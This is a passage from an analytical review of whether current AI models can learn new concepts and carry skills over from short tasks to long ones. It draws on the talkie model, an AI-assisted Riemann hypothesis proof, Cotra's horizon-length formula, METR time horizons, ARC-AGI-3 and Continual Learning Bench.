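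This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument less relevant to jobs. If recombination is enough for a day's skilled programming, it may be enough for much other work. The critic said much the same about AI research, where statistics, deep learning and the theory of computation already have well-developed concepts and many easy improvements remain. Byrnes himself says the training data contain so many concepts that a model can do quite a lot without others.

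Several participants suggested feeding results from the network's top layer back into the bottom one, which would remove the serial limit without any writing. Byrnes accepts that a network with a billion numbers of internal memory could in principle imitate the billion weights of another learner. But he thinks training would never find such a solution, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the learner itself.

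### Attempts to imitate a learner

In very simple cases, imitation does produce a learner. The network that Duan and colleagues trained on recorded games of the Gittins strategy came to play unfamiliar slot machines about as well as the strategy itself. One participant in the discussion built a small recurrent network that imitated another slot-machine strategy for 50 steps and then continued to learn successfully up to the 100th. Both strategies require storing only a few numbers for each machine, whereas a deep Q network has hundreds of thousands of weights. These results therefore support the idea that learning can be imitated in principle, but they provide little evidence about the large learners Byrnes has in mind.

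In 2022, Laskin and colleagues tried something closer to the Breakout example by training a transformer on the recorded progress of reinforcement-learning programs. Byrnes finds this line of research misleading because a student that has watched a teacher discover how to beat a game can use the same trick to beat it quickly, which doesn't show that the student learned how to make discoveries. A commenter offered a later paper as a counterexample, then admitted to misreading its main graph.

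Byrnes proposes a clean test in which the recordings stop well before the teacher has finished improving, and researchers check whether the student goes on to do better than anything in them. He knows of no paper reporting that a student has done so, and takes this as a sign that it doesn't happen. That inference is reasonable but weak, since few people may have run the test.

### A model that stops at 1930

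Nobody has run the linear-algebra experiment. The closest is talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained only on English text from before 1931. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), the training data was 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Linear algebra was well established by 1931, but computer programming didn't exist.

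The developers gave talkie a few example Python programs and tested it on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. In one problem, it saw a function that encodes text with a rotation cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. The decoder is almost identical but subtracts where the encoder adds, so a model could write it with very little idea of what a program is.

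Poor performance on the other problems would also be weak evidence, because it could result from errors in the training text. The developers had to transcribe old printed pages by machine, and The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that a model trained on standard machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Good performance could overstate the model's ability, because later knowledge can leak into the training data, for example through a 1925 book with newer additions. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists a modern counterpart with the same design and the same amount of training computation, which helps to separate the effect of the old text from the effect of the model's size.

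A closer test of Byrnes's prediction would be to put a whole programming textbook in the context of such a model, train a copy of the model on the same textbook, and set both of them exercises that the book doesn't answer. If the copy learned to program and the original did not, that would be good evidence that the concepts have to be in the weights. If neither learned, the model might be too small, or one textbook might not be enough. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a series of models on the text available at successive dates, so that social scientists could avoid giving a model knowledge of the future. Researchers could use a series like this to repeat the test with ideas from different years.

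*Introducing talkie* also suggests a harder test, in which the model has to arrive at a later idea by itself. Its examples are Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. It also cites Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

### New concepts in AI mathematics

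Mathematics already provides something like this harder test, because AI systems have proved theorems that people had failed to prove for generations. In March, Byrnes supported his view by saying that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, for all their achievements, had not produced useful new concepts. The proofs of autumn 2026 are much more impressive than anything he could have had in mind then.

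In October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Number theorists have worked through it. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof uses hidden connections between old concepts and introduces no new ones, though mathematicians had long expected a proof to need them. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

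Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude followed with a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, as saying in March that he expected such a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. Only a new type of mathematics would clearly go beyond recombining existing ideas.

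From what mathematicians can make out so far, the announced proof looks more like a connection between existing ideas. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a related result in an easier setting. Stepanov's method depends on counting repeated zeros, which have no obvious counterpart in the ordinary whole numbers. Claude proposed replacing the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, an existing way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, with about √X steps for a sum of length X. In the announcement reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge expects this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists the other main tools, such as Galois representations and Iwasawa-type bounds,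 which number theorists have used for decades.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador measures how widely the proof ranges by sorting the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covers 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps join two different fields. Both figures are the highest of the five. Zador concludes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. His analysis is only weak evidence for this, because his software assigned steps to fields largely by the names of files and results, and a wide-ranging proof could still contain a new concept.

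Other reactions are more open. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects several from the first days. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed what its new ideas might lead to. Williams thinks it is too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the British mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said more bluntly that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

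So far, people have understood only the easier parts of the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide that derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime numbers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements and doesn't prove any of them outright, although the computer-checked proof does. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation that also leaves out the central arithmetic bound. If the proof contains a new concept, it is most likely in that bound.

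It is also hard to say how much of the thinking was Claude's. Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right version of the full problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage can't tell how much of Alpöge's success with AI comes from skill and how much from better models and more computing power, and still looks forward to understanding the proof (Persiflage, *Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026).

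There is no sharp line between a new concept and a new combination of old ones. A matrix is a table of numbers with a rule for multiplication, and both tables and multiplication were ancient when Arthur Cayley put them together in the nineteenth century. It counts as a new concept because people named it and then used it to think about other things. By that standard, the chain of theta lifts will be a concept rather than a trick if mathematicians or AI systems start using it to prove other theorems more easily, and nobody can tell that in the first weeks.

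The mathematics is therefore consistent with Byrnes's view but suggests that the view matters less. Zador recounts that in October 2026 Tao said the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI and thought that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The hypothesis was proved five weeks later. If Claude did this by recombining known ideas, recombination can achieve much more than almost anyone thought, and a model that can't form concepts may still do work that people expected to require them.

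### The weakest premise

The claim that written notes can't help a reader who lacks the concepts is the weakest part of the argument. A pure imitator runs with fixed weights by definition, and the transformer architecture limits the number of serial steps. But the claim about notes is a prediction about every text that could be put in a context window, and nobody has tested it on a large model. The small transformers that Kirsch and colleagues trained learned unfamiliar tasks from examples in context, without having the answers in their weights, though those tasks didn't require concepts that build on one another.

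The work on the Riemann hypothesis also counts against the strongest version. It took about six weeks by Alpöge's timeline, from 6 October to 16 November, and each advance built on results that were only days or weeks old. By Rubinstein's count, the final theorems depend on 1,484,729 separately checked declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems). Unless Anthropic retrained Claude during those weeks, the model was building on a large body of interconnected new material that it could only have had in context. Byrnes could reply that the new results were made of familiar concepts, and that the proof-checking language Lean flagged Claude's wrong steps, whereas people invented mathematics without such a checker.

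This matters more for tasks that require many new concepts, each building on the last. Byrnes imagines a data centre full of geniuses who are sealed inside for a hundred years and develop entire new sciences. He may well be right that a model with fixed weights could never do that. But the software engineer who realises that a dozen bugs are cases of one unnamed problem needs only one new concept, and can explain it to a colleague in a paragraph of words they both already know.

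## Whether practice on short, known tasks carries over to long and new ones

Byrnes's critic expected models to become better learners as their practice tasks got longer. But longer tasks give a model less feedback for the same amount of work. If models can learn to learn mostly from short tasks, AI could take on open-ended work much sooner than if they need long ones.

### Horizon length

Horizon length is how much work a model must do before its work can be scored. In pretraining it is a single token, since the corpus already contains the right continuation. For a chess program that learns only from wins and losses, it is a whole game. If an agent works on a tax return for two hours before anybody can score the result, the horizon is two hours.

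Arithmetic can be trained over a short horizon because each answer is right or wrong by itself. Training a system directly in meta-learning, or learning to learn, requires a long horizon because each example is a whole learning episode. For AdA, DeepMind's game-playing agent, an episode of 13 attempts lasted under nine minutes, whereas a working year of 2,000 hours is about 14,000 times as long.

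### Cotra's formula

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI) would become affordable. For most of her scenarios she used the formula

C = F × H × D.

F is the computation a model uses per second of model time, meaning the time a person would need for a similar amount of thinking. H is the horizon length in seconds, and D is the number of examples. D depends on the model's size but not on H, because each example counts as one piece of feedback however long it takes.

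As an illustration with round numbers, suppose F is 10¹⁵ operations per second and D is 10¹³ examples. Training then needs 10²⁸ operations if the horizon is one second, and 3,600 times as many, or 3.6 × 10³¹, if it is one hour. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, the first model costs $10 billion and the second $36 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year.

Cotra did not know which horizon was right, so she gave 20% probability to short horizons of up to about 17 minutes, 30% to medium ones of up to about 12 days, and 15% to long ones of up to about 32 years. The rest went to other ways of estimating the requirement and to the possibility that all the estimates were too low. One reason she took the longer horizons seriously was meta-learning. Evolution selected people partly for how well they pick up new skills over a lifetime, and a developer who had to select models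 in the same way would need very long episodes.

Moving from one of these ranges to the next requires about a thousand times more computation. If affordable computation grows threefold a year, that increase takes a little over six years; if it grows tenfold a year, it takes three. Cotra's median date was 2052. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think meta-learning might not be necessary, which made short-horizon training more likely to be enough. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later analysis by a critic named Crox, who found that she had underestimated the growth of effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. Faster growth brings every date forward and shortens the delay that a long horizon causes.

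Some critics objected that if horizon length mattered this much, researchers would already see its effect when they measure how performance improves with computation. But many of those measurements come from pretraining, where the horizon is always one token, so they could hardly show the effect of a longer one.

### How little a pass or fail teaches

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a related argument in 2025 about reinforcement learning. A pass or fail at the end of an attempt gives training at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

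−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 when it succeeds one time in ten, and 0.08 when it succeeds one time in a hundred. Suppose an attempt takes 100,000 tokens. Training then learns at most one bit from all of them, whereas in pretraining a single token that the model had given a probability of one half already provides a bit. Ord's estimate was that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining does. Tasks that are ten times as long reduce it by another factor of ten.

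Ord found signs of this in charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times more to answer the questions raised it from about 20% to 80%. He estimated that matching the second improvement would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The first large increases were feasible because developers started with so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the training total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that developers had little room left to improve models this way and that AI timelines should be longer.

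His arithmetic is right for tasks with a single score at the end, but some bits are more useful than others. One bit about whether a program works may improve a model more than thousands of bits about a writer's choice of adjectives. Developers can also shorten the horizon by scoring intermediate steps, as Mowshowitz pointed out about tax returns.

The forecast has done less well. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic. Most of that increase comes from AI's help with research, so it shows that a company can progress quickly despite inefficient reinforcement learning, not that reinforcement learning has become efficient.

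### The rival prediction

In Cotra's formula, all examples have the same horizon, but a developer could train a model on 10¹³ one-second examples and finish with some one-hour ones. With the numbers above, a million one-hour examples would add 0.04% to the training compute, and a billion would add 36%. People who expect skills to carry over think a small number of long examples would be enough, because the model would already have learned most of what a long task requires from the short ones.

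Practice on short tasks could carry over to long ones by making each step more reliable. If a task has n steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, it finishes the task with probability pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of finishing 693. If practice cuts the error rate by a factor of ten, the model can therefore finish tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate, without training on long ones. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes does better. But the calculation assumes that a long task is only a chain of short ones. It leaves out work in which later steps depend on an idea the model had to form hours earlier.

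Pretraining also gives models some practice with long text, without separate training. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at once and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it saw roughly 150 million full-length stretches. In each, it could use the beginning to predict the end. Longer stretches are scarcer. Olmo 3's corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens would fill a million-token window only 5.9 million times, and very few documents are that long.

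If task length is a serious obstacle, developers should need much more training on long tasks each time they extend the length that models can manage, and progress should be mostly confined to the kinds of long task that the models practised. If practice on short tasks carries over, the length that models can manage should grow steadily as their basic skills improve, including in fields where developers did little training on long tasks. Models should also fail at long tasks for much the same reasons as at short ones.

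### How long a task models can finish

Since 2025, METR has measured the length of tasks that AI models can do. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length, in human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this a time horizon. This report calls it "task length" because it measures the difficulty of tasks that a finished model can do, and "time horizon" could be confused with horizon length in training.

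*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the task length of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Task length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, but this increase implies a doubling every three to four months. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March the best model had already reached half that length, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative.

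The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and the best models now complete most of the collection. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

Several people have checked whether the trend depends on how METR calculates it. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. A consistent error as large as the differences between people would move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant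 of the analysis. The exact number of hours is therefore doubtful, but the finding of rapid growth holds unless the people METR hired for the harder tasks were also systematically faster.

The time a task takes humans may be a misleading measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part, because above 30 minutes each doubling of human time adds about the same amount of difficulty.

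The choice of tasks is a more important limitation. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. The people whose working times set the task lengths were new to the projects, as a freelancer would be. METR warns that most jobs are messier, and that AI agents succeed substantially less often when reviewers judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It found similar growth in other fields, though starting from very different task lengths. This partly supports carry-over, but almost none of these measurements involve the knowledge an employee builds up over months.

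### Research work inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how well coding agents do work that OpenAI's researchers give them. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help. It also reports that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model).

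Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used these data and similar figures from Google to criticise extrapolations of METR's trend. His figures imply that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The extrapolations were converted from a general index of benchmark scores, not based on METR's own tests of these models, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses.

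The OpenAI figures also suggest that the type of task matters more than its length. If agents failed because small errors added up, a success rate of 80% at 12 minutes would fall to about 4% (0.8¹⁵) at three hours, which is 15 times as long. The rate for tasks of two to four hours is 46%. Agents at OpenAI evidently do some kinds of long task well and some kinds of short task badly. The comparison is rough, because researchers may delegate a long task only when they expect it to succeed.

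People also do part of the work on the longest tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. One correction can save an agent hours of work in the wrong direction, so a count of completed tasks may overstate what the agents can do alone.

### From checkable tasks to others

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, so it matters whether practice in such fields improves performance elsewhere. Several studies from 2025 tested this on small open models.

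In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other fields. They then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, and found that the training method affected whether the gains carried over. Copies trained by reinforcement learning improved in other fields too, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

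In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng and colleagues used 92,000 checkable problems from six fields. Models improved at mathematics, code and science after practice in other fields, but improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only after practice on those tasks. The first three fields are common in pretraining text and the other three are rare, so reinforcement learning may have carried over mainly by drawing out abilities the model had partly learned in pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, by Yue and colleagues, is consistent with this explanation. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both were given many attempts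 at each.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simple arcade games such as Snake. The model then scored higher on tests of mathematics with pictures, although its training on the games had included no equations or worked solutions. Familiarity with the subject does not easily explain this improvement, but the test questions were still short and had definite answers.

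All these models are far smaller than current products and were trained only briefly. METR has recently tested much stronger ones. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on a new set of METR tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them that required judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

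These results fit the view that practice on checkable tasks carries over poorly to judgement, but they are less clear as evidence about learning. METR's staff know exactly which evaluations they need, so a capable outsider might also disappoint them on the first attempt. The most informative test would compare a system's first attempt with its tenth, with detailed criticism after each attempt in between.

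### ARC-AGI-3

METR's tasks are long but mostly of familiar kinds, whereas those in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, are short and of unfamiliar kinds. Each is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a direction key, clicking a cell or undoing a move. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal from what each action does. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. People need at most about 20 minutes for a game.

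The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The games use no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), random play must not solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts. The designers treated two games as too similar if one short program could solve both.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For a level that a typical successful person finishes in h actions and the model finishes in a actions, the score is

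S = [min(1.15, h/a)]².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%, though in practice the foundation stops a model at about five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A model's score on a game can't exceed the share of levels it completes, so a total of 100% requires finishing every game about as efficiently as people do, or more efficiently.

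In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model would score 0.50% if it finished only the first level of about one in thirteen five-level games, at human efficiency, and no levels in the others. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A model would score 70.3% if it completed every level with 19% more actions than people need. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup.

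### How far preparation explains the rise

The scoring method accounts for part of the steep rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months, though such a rise also naturally raises the suspicion of special preparation. A model that goes from using five times as many actions as a human to 1.25 times as many raises its score for a level from 4% to 64%. A model must also finish one level before it can score on the next, so a modest improvement at the start of a game can make many more points available.

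Companies could have prepared for the games in three ways, and the benchmark guards against some better than others. The first is to memorise particular games. The foundation publishes 25 games as demonstrations and keeps 110 private, 55 of which are used to test commercial models. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, so memorising the published ones would not help much.

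A developer can also build a harness with strategies for these games. The foundation hired researchers to do this for three published games and then tested the harnesses on others. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke raised the score of Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%, but it didn't help in another game, where the score was 0.0% with and without it. The official test therefore gives every model the same short instructions and no tools, and it doesn't count results on the published games. *VISTA* (2026), a visual harness, was tested on those 25 published games, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model learns by itself.

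The third way is much harder to rule out. A company could generate thousands or millions of similar games and use them for reinforcement learning. Something like this probably happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which were coloured-grid puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of the colours, though its instructions included neither the numbering nor the benchmark's name. Outsiders don't know what the companies trained on in 2026, but the companies had the format, 25 examples and a strong commercial reason to do well.

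Such training probably explains a good part of the rise, but the result would still be meaningful. A model that has practised on a million games still has to discover the rules of a new private one within a few hundred actions, with its weights fixed. Like AdA, it has learned to learn within a family of tasks. The argument that training gives models no general ability to learn therefore depends on how wide that family is. The difference between 70.3% and 100% came from the setup around the model, so some of the apparent limit on learning was due to how the standard test let the model work.

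To measure the effect of practice, researchers could test the same models on unfamiliar interactive tasks in a different format, such as simulated laboratory equipment with invented physical laws. If GPT-6.2 Astra improved on earlier models there about as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3, practice on similar games could not be the main explanation. If it barely improved, its 70.3% score would mostly reflect practice. Either way, the ARC-AGI-3 games last only minutes, so a high score does not show whether a model could keep learning for weeks.

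### Which results would count

A result counts against the argument to the extent that it is more likely if the argument is wrong than if it is right. A high score that special preparation could easily produce is likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence against the argument.

| Result | Weight against the argument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After training almost entirely on short tasks, a model with fixed weights completes month-long projects of an unfamiliar kind to an employer's standard | Strong | It would combine length, novelty and human judgement |
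| Practice in more fields makes models learn a very different field from fewer examples | Strong | Better selection among stored skills would not explain it |
| A model learns a field missing from its training data out of a textbook and solves problems that the book doesn't answer | Strong | Byrnes predicts that this will fail |
| A human-level score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup | Weak to moderate | The games are new, but practice on similar ones may help |
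| Longer task lengths on METR's checkable tasks | Weak | Training on long tasks of the same kind could produce them |
| Reinforcement learning in mathematics improves programming | Weak | Both are common in pretraining and easy to check |
| A perfect score on the published ARC-AGI-3 games | None | A program that replays human moves achieves it |
| Better recall of earlier conversations | None | It requires storage, not learning a skill |

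The first row would count most if the developer disclosed how much long-task training it had used. Otherwise, critics could reasonably reply that the company had trained the system on long tasks instead of relying on practice with short ones to carry over. Improvement across a sequence of related tasks would also be strong evidence, if it came from experience and not from a better starting point.

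A worked example shows how much the question of preparation matters. Let A be the claim that present training gives models no general ability to learn, and suppose somebody initially believes it with a probability of 60%. The evidence E is a score of about 70% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup within eight months. All the numbers are illustrative. If A is false, E has a probability of 0.8. If A is true, E could happen only through heavy preparation, and has a probability of 0.3. Bayes' rule gives

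P(A | E) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.50 = 36%.

Someone who thinks companies almost always prepare for prominent benchmarks, and that this preparation usually works, might put the probability of E at 0.6 even if A is true. The probability of A then falls only slightly, from 60% to 0.36 / 0.68, or 53%. For comparison, suppose a model completed the month-long projects in the first row, and that this had a probability of 0.3 if A is false but only 0.02 if A is true. The probability of A would then fall from 60% to 9%.

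The same training probably raised both the ARC-AGI-3 scores and METR's task lengths, so multiplying the updates from these results as if they were independent would overstate the evidence. For anyone who has already taken one into account, the other deserves less weight.

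## Learning from experience with fixed weights

An AI system that does well on the tenth task in a series may have learned from the first nine, or it may have been good at such tasks from the start. This difference matters when assessing the premise that models trained with current methods don't learn anything lasting after release. If its weights are fixed, a system can learn from earlier tasks only through its harness and context window. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, most of the field now treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

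### Ways to carry experience forward

Suppose an agent has to answer 40 questions about a shop's undocumented database, which it can query before answering. While working on the first question, it discovers that the shop stores prices for electronics in cents and all other prices in dollars. There are several ways to make this discovery available for the second question.

The simplest approach is to keep everything. The harness puts the full record of all earlier questions, including queries, results and feedback, in front of each new question. The model can then go back to details that didn't seem important at the time. But if each question in a series of 40 adds 5,000 tokens, the last one starts with 195,000 tokens of history, and the model takes in 3.9 million tokens of history over the whole series. Eventually the record no longer fits in the context window. Outdated facts also stay in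 the record next to their corrections.

Replacing the record with a summary frees up space. The summary will probably keep a fact such as "electronics prices are in cents", but it often omits the reason for a choice, as Patel found with Claude Code.

An agent with a notepad rewrites its notes as it works, and the harness shows it the latest version at each step. The danger is that the agent writes down a hasty conclusion and later treats it as fact. If it writes "all prices are in cents" after the first question, it will later wrongly divide the price of office chairs by a hundred, and the notes will no longer contain the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

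A retrieval system splits experience into short statements, stores them, and searches for the ones most similar to the current question. This keeps the context short however long the history gets, but the search fails when the useful memory doesn't resemble the question. For example, a question about which department did best in March may not bring up a statement about cents.

Finally, the agent can save a procedure, such as a script that converts the prices and combines the right tables, and run it whenever a similar question comes up. This saves work and avoids slips. But after somebody reorganises the database, the old script may still run and return plausible numbers from an outdated column.

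These methods date back to at least 2023, when *CLIN* described an agent with fixed weights that kept updating a memory as it did tasks such as growing a plant in a simulated world. Its experience raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks. Further memory updates added another 17 points in the new environments and 7 points on the new tasks.

Even perfect storage would not be enough, because a model can be given the right fact and not use it. In a pilot experiment in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that demonstrably had the correct fact in their context failed to act on it 45% to 53% of the time, depending on the implementation. Improvements can also undo one another. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang (2026) tested software that repeatedly improves an agent and found that the improvements added up only when the process checked that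 changes had not broken anything that worked before.

### Measuring what experience adds

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure how much a system learns, separately from how good it already is. In a talk about the project (Snorkel AI, *Continual Learning Bench*, 2026), its leader Parth Asawa explains why giving a model the problems of an existing benchmark one after another would not be enough. Solving the first problem of a mathematics competition does little to prepare anybody for the second, because the problems share nothing that a learner could discover.

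The researchers therefore wrote new series of tasks that meet three conditions. A system must start well below the maximum score. The tasks must share some structure specific to them, so that the system cannot have learned it in pretraining. And earlier tasks must produce observations or feedback that help with later ones.

Each system then goes through a series twice. In one run it keeps whatever it likes from task to task, and in the other the researchers reset it completely before each task. The gain on task t is the difference in score:

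gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(reset).

A task that is hard for the system is hard in both runs, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To compare systems and tasks, the researchers divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (r̄_experience − r̄_reset) / (r_max − r̄_reset).

Here are two invented systems on a series where the maximum average score is 1:

| | System A | System B |
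|---|---|---|
| Average score when reset | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Average score with experience | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Gain | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Largest possible gain | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Normalised gain | 10% | 40% |

System A scores higher throughout and is the better choice for work that is needed today, but System B learned much more. The normalised gain also has a weakness. A system may start badly because of a trivial confusion that a single example clears up, so a large gain may reflect little learning. Asawa accepts this and recommends considering the gain alongside the score and the cost.

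### Six series of tasks

The benchmark has 301 tasks in six series. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, captured 25.4% of the available gain. This figure is an average of very different results, which the last column of the table shows, calculated from the published scores.

| Series | What there is to discover | What changes along the way | Share of available gain |
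|---|---|---|---|
| 12 yearly forecasts of furniture sales | Steady growth rates for groups of products and cities | The agent sees a different store each year, and irrelevant data columns appear | 71% |
| 40 questions about a product database | Units, abbreviations and table layout | A migration after question 20 | 25% |
| 90 scans of a radio band | A fixed set of 13 channels that are often silent | More channels become visible in two later stages | 24% |
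| 19 bug fixes | Where things are and how the project runs its tests | A switch to a second project after nine bugs | 23% |
| 20 estimates of survival with a fictional disease | The factors that determine survival | Five studies with different variables and biased samples | 7% |
| 120 hands of poker | The fixed strategy of each opponent | Four changes of opponent | 3% |

Without the sales forecasts, the average would be about 16%. The system learned a great deal in sales forecasting but almost nothing in survival estimation or poker. The survival estimates were hard partly because the agent was never told its scores and had to work out for itself how the studies were related. In poker, it won about 317 big blinds (a unit of betting) when reset before every hand and 340 with its full history. An expert who knew the opponents' strategies in advance would have won about 1,139.

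The 25.4% figure also slightly understates the learning, because nobody could capture 100%. A perfect score requires answering every database question without an exploratory query and fixing every bug in one step, but even someone who had memorised the database would normally need one query to count something. Nobody has yet published how well people do, though Snorkel AI's project web page, *Continual Learning Bench*, mentions work on human baselines for some of the tasks.

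### Plain context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues compared five ways of storing experience, though they did not test every method with every model. Mem0 is a retrieval system, which they set to return the ten most relevant memories. ACE updates a playbook of advice after each task. Claude Code and Codex, its OpenAI counterpart, summarise the record when it gets long. The table shows normalised gain.

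| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 20.1% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
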